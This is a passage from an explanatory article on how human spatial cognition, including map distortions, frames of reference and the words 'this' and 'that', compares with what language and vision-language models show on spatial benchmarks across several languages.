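Errors about real places are harder to reconcile with an accurate mental map. In 1978, Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people to indicate the direction from one city to another. People tended to place Reno, Nevada, to the northeast of San Diego, California, although it is slightly west of due north. Stevens and Coupe proposed that people store locations in a hierarchy. On this account, people know that Reno is in Nevada, that San Diego is in California and that Nevada is east of California, and they infer that Reno is east of San Diego. People made similar errors after studying invented maps on which the relative positions of two regions conflicted with those of the towns inside them.

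This looks much more like a set of links than a single layout. It also fits other evidence that people rely heavily on associations when they navigate (cited in Gatti and colleagues, 2022, *Spatial representations without spatial computations*).

*Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 for the same error, using 14 questions about directions such as northeast. The positions of larger regions could mislead in seven of the questions. The models were right 45 to 55 percent of the time overall and did significantly worse on those seven. The study describes this as a human-like misconception.

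But the models could have made these errors without representing space as people do. The center of Nevada is almost three degrees of longitude east of the center of California. If a model encoded only each city's state and placed the city at the state's center, it would put Reno east of San Diego without any hierarchical reasoning. This explanation is plausible because probes on Llama-2-7B recovered countries much better than positions within them.

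#### How far "above" extends

Human spatial words also lack sharp boundaries. In 1996, Gordon Logan and Daniel Sadler showed people an O at the center of a seven-by-seven grid and an X in one of the other 48 cells. People rated from 1 to 9 how well a sentence such as "The X is above the O" described each picture. For "above", ratings were high directly above the O, declined gradually to either side, and were low for cells level with or below it. Logan and Sadler called this pattern a spatial template. It resembles the cone that Zwarts and Gärdenfors proposed, but with a gradual slope instead of a fixed edge. *Modular Mechanistic Networks* (2018) notes that other objects in the scene can change the template.

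A direction vector can produce such a template if acceptability depends on the angle from it, so graded regions are compatible with Euclidean axes. But to use "above" as people do, a model must represent both the axes and how quickly the word becomes less appropriate as the angle increases.

Human judgments may not be static either. Franconeri and colleagues (2012) tracked attention through electrical activity in the brain and found that people's attention shifted from one object to the other, even though they felt they were judging both at once. They suggest that the brain may encode a fixed arrangement as a sequence over time. A layout of points also leaves out whether one object supports or contains another. Woo, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *A benchmark dataset for perceiving object spatial relationships*, point to evidence that people see these relations automatically.

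#### The case for a coherent mental layout

Khemlani and colleagues still argue that people reason with a small internal layout. In their theory, a person represents a fork, scissors and a spoon as three tokens in a row and reads relations from the arrangement. The fork can't be both left and not left of the spoon in one layout, so a person has to build a second layout to consider the alternative.

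The researchers' computer model, mReasoner, finds the objects in an image, puts their labels in a grid and reads relations from the grid. Its judgments had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 100 participants. The researchers chose the best of 150 settings using the same data, so this result is weaker evidence than the same correlation on new data would be. A simple mathematical definition of each relation also matched 94 percent of people's answers, so scenes with only two balls probably can't show whether people build a layout.

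Human spatial intuition doesn't provide one clear target for models to match. People seem to represent small scenes as coherent layouts and geography as looser links between places, and they use some directions more easily than others.

### One scene, several correct descriptions

People also disagree about which words fit a scene, even when they agree on where everything is. The words depend on a frame of reference, the viewpoint or set of axes that gives "left" and "behind" their meaning. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a scene in which a camera faces the side of a car and a ball lies on the far side. From the camera's viewpoint, the ball is behind the car. If the car points to the left of the picture, the ball is also to the car's right.

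The first description uses a relative frame, which depends on an observer. The second uses an intrinsic frame, which depends on the car's front and back. A speaker could also use an absolute frame and say the ball is north of the car. That description stays true if the observer moves or the car turns around.

Languages differ in which frame of reference their speakers prefer. The linguist Stephen Levinson and his colleagues tested whether this preference extends to tasks without words. They showed people a row of toys on one table, had them turn around, and asked them to make the same row on another table. Suppose a person faces north and sees a cow to the left of a pig, so the cow is also to the west. After turning to face south, the person can keep the cow on the left or keep it to the west, but not both. Dutch speakers usually kept it on the left. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language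 that describes even small arrangements with words for "uphill" and "downhill", usually kept its position relative to the surrounding land.

Levinson took this as evidence that language shapes how people remember space. Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman later found that American students switched between the two solutions, both of them correct, depending on the landmarks they could see. The choice may therefore be a flexible habit.

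#### Three meanings of "in front"

Even within a relative frame, languages differ in how they apply the observer's directions to an object with no front of its own. Suppose an observer sees a red ball beyond a blue ball and to its right. Let the first coordinate point to the observer's right and the second point away from the observer, so the red ball is at (1, 1) relative to the blue one. A convention turns this position into an amount of "right" and an amount of "in front":

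$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{right} \\ \text{front} \end{pmatrix} = A \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix *A* depends on the language. In the table, negative values mean "left" and "behind".

| Convention | Example | *A* | Where is the red ball? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected | English | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$ | Behind the blue ball and to its right |
| Rotated | Tamil | $\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$ | Behind the blue ball and to its left |
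| Translated | Hausa | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | In front of the blue ball and to its right |

Tamil speakers treat the blue ball as if it were a person facing the observer. Hausa speakers treat it as if it faced the same way as the observer. English speakers treat it like the observer's mirror image, with its front toward the observer and its right side on the observer's right.

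All three conventions satisfy the formal definition from Tehenan and colleagues, because each has perpendicular axes, opposites that are negations of each other, and relations that can be added together. A model could therefore have a perfect spatial world model by that definition and still misinterpret a Hausa speaker's spatial terms.

### Which frame do vision-language models choose?

Lee and colleagues tested nine vision-language models on computer-generated scenes. They moved a ball around another object in steps of 10 degrees and asked whether the ball was to the left, to the right, in front or behind. When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, six models preferred the camera's. For objects without a front, the same six preferred the English convention. The other three showed no clear preference, and at least some of them often failed to recognize which objects were in the picture.

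The models did much worse when the question specified a viewpoint other than the camera's. GPT-4o, for example, was right 78 percent of the time from the camera's viewpoint. Its average over three viewpoints was 60 percent, which implies an average of about 51 percent from the other two, those of the reference object and of another person in the scene. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

The models also did better on left and right than on front and behind, whereas people in Franklin and Tversky's study found front and back easier. The models' pattern makes sense because an image shows left and right directly, while depth has to be inferred. Steering Llama also worked unevenly across directions, and almost never for "behind". The comparison is loose, because Franklin and Tversky measured response times for imagined scenes, while the model studies measured accuracy or steering. But it shows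 that a model can handle some axes better than others without being similar to people.

Newer studies report the same weakness. *4MT-VLM* (2026) cites a test of 43 models that found a strong bias toward the camera's viewpoint, on questions that people answered with 91 percent accuracy. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) varied the angle between the model's viewpoint and that of a figure in the image. The GPT models' accuracy mostly fell as the angle grew. Reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, did well at 0 and 180 degrees but failed in between.

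That second pattern suggests that models use a shortcut. At 180 degrees, a model only has to swap "left" with "right" and "front" with "behind". At 90 degrees, what was on the left is now in front or behind, so swapping opposites gives the wrong answer. People seem to solve related problems differently, by turning the object in their minds. In an experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, the time people took to match two views of an object grew steadily with the angle between them.

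#### The same scene in other languages

Lee and colleagues also translated their questions into 109 languages and put them to GPT-4o. They scored how far its answers departed from each convention, so a lower score means a closer match. In Tamil, it scored 40.4 for the English convention and 55.2 for the Tamil one, and in Hausa, 41.0 for the English convention and 53.0 for the Hausa one. Its answers were closer to the English convention in both languages, so it had apparently learned their words without learning how their speakers use them.

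Some caution is necessary because Google's translation service produced the questions, and the human preferences came from earlier research on these languages. Hausa also allows the English reading, though it is less common.

Language affects other spatial tasks as well. *MazeEval* (2025) reports that most models could solve mazes three or four sizes larger in English than in Icelandic, and attributes this mainly to the smaller amount of Icelandic training text. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* also found a moderate dependence on language.

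### Direct comparisons with people

*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether language models can connect spatial words to a scene after seeing examples of only some of them. The models were shown small grid worlds drawn in text, with examples of what a word such as "left" meant there, and were then tested on related words such as "right". Small models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 handled several words that the examples hadn't covered. It had apparently learned from text how the words relate to one another, so a few examples were enough to connect them to the grid. This shows that a model can learn people's spatial vocabulary, but not that it represents a scene as people do.

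Human-like labels can be misleading in the same way. Li, Carstensen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets*, asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to describe 71 pictures, such as a cup on a table, with a single spatial word. In seven languages for which they had at least 13 speakers each, an average of 91 percent of the model's words matched the word used by at least one speaker. When they removed the pictures and gave the model only the names of the two objects, the average was 90 percent.

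The model could match people's descriptions without seeing the pictures, partly because the prompt included a label for each picture in another language, usually English. It had also learned from text that cups are usually on tables.

#### "This" and "that"

"This" and "that" are a good test of perspective because their meaning depends on where the speaker is. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) used the two words to test 320 English and Chinese speakers and five language models. In one question, the reader is Ava, who is at one end of a table with Irie at the other. There are three plates of fruit, one near each person and one in the middle. Someone says "Eat this plate" or "Eat that plate", and the reader has to say which plates are left.

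They conclude that the models don't understand the contrast between "this" and "that", mainly because the models often chose "All of the above", which people almost never did. But the detailed results suggest a different interpretation. The table shows the English answers from people and GPT-5.1. An "expected" answer treats "this" as the plate near the speaker and "that" as the plate at the far end, and a "reversed" answer does the opposite. An answer that named only one of the two remaining end and middle plates also counts if it fits only one of these readings.

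| Instruction | People: expected / reversed | GPT-5.1: expected / reversed | GPT-5.1: all of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava says "this" | 77% / 18% | 80% / 0% | 20% |
| Ava says "that" | 82% / 19% | 54% / 0% | 40% |
| Irie says "this" | 63% / 37% | 70% / 0% | 26% |
| Irie says "that" | 64% / 34% | 36% / 0% | 46% |

Neither GPT-5.1 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro ever reversed the two words in English. When GPT-5.1 chose a direction, it always took the speaker's perspective, while about a third of English speakers kept Ava's perspective when Irie was speaking. GPT-5.1's answers differed from people's partly because they were more consistent.

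"All of the above" is still wrong, though the format may have encouraged it. Two plates remain, so a model that thinks it can pick only one option has no correct choice. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the expected pair 80 percent of the time, up from 34 percent, when the instruction also included a clear pronoun, as in "that plate of yours".

The human answers also differed by language. When Irie said "this", 86 percent of Chinese speakers took her perspective. But when Ava said "that", they split almost evenly over which end of the table she meant. No model reproduced these differences. A model that matched English speakers perfectly would have matched Chinese speakers badly.

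Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, tested the choice between words like "this" and "that" with images of a disk 0.25, 1.5 or 2.75 meters away. People switch from "this" to "that" as the disk gets farther away, but the two Gemma 3 models hardly changed their choice. Japanese and Korean also have a word for the middle distance, and in those languages the models almost never used the word for distant things. The models' poor image recognition limits this evidence. When asked in Japanese, the smaller Gemma model identified the shape and color on the disk in only 12 of 60 images, and the researchers left the rest out of the analysis.

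### Should a system copy human distortions?

Whether a model should represent space as people do depends on whether the question is about physical facts or the meaning of words. A navigation system that copied people's mistakes about where Reno is would send them the wrong way. But the meaning of "in front of" depends on how people use it. If Hausa speakers usually call the far side of a ball its front, a robot that follows the English convention will misunderstand them, even if its map is accurate.

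A useful system should therefore store positions accurately and translate them for the person using it. It also needs information about human errors, stored as facts about people rather than as part of its own map. If a driver expects Reno to be northeast of San Diego, the system can point out that the road will lead slightly west. Franklin and Tversky's results suggest that someone who needs to act quickly may understand "the door in front of you" sooner than "the door on your left", so a system could favor landmarks in front of that person.

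Translation won't always give a single answer. Since Chinese speakers split almost evenly over which plate "that" meant, a robot that always took the far plate would often be wrong. It would do better to ask, or to look at where the speaker is pointing.

Keeping the map separate from the translation would also let engineers check each on its own. They could test for this separation by showing a model one scene, asking about it in English and in Hausa, and comparing the positions that a probe reads from its hidden states. The positions should stay the same, but "in front" and "behind" should swap between the two languages. GPT-4o would fail the second part of this test because it used the English convention in both languages.
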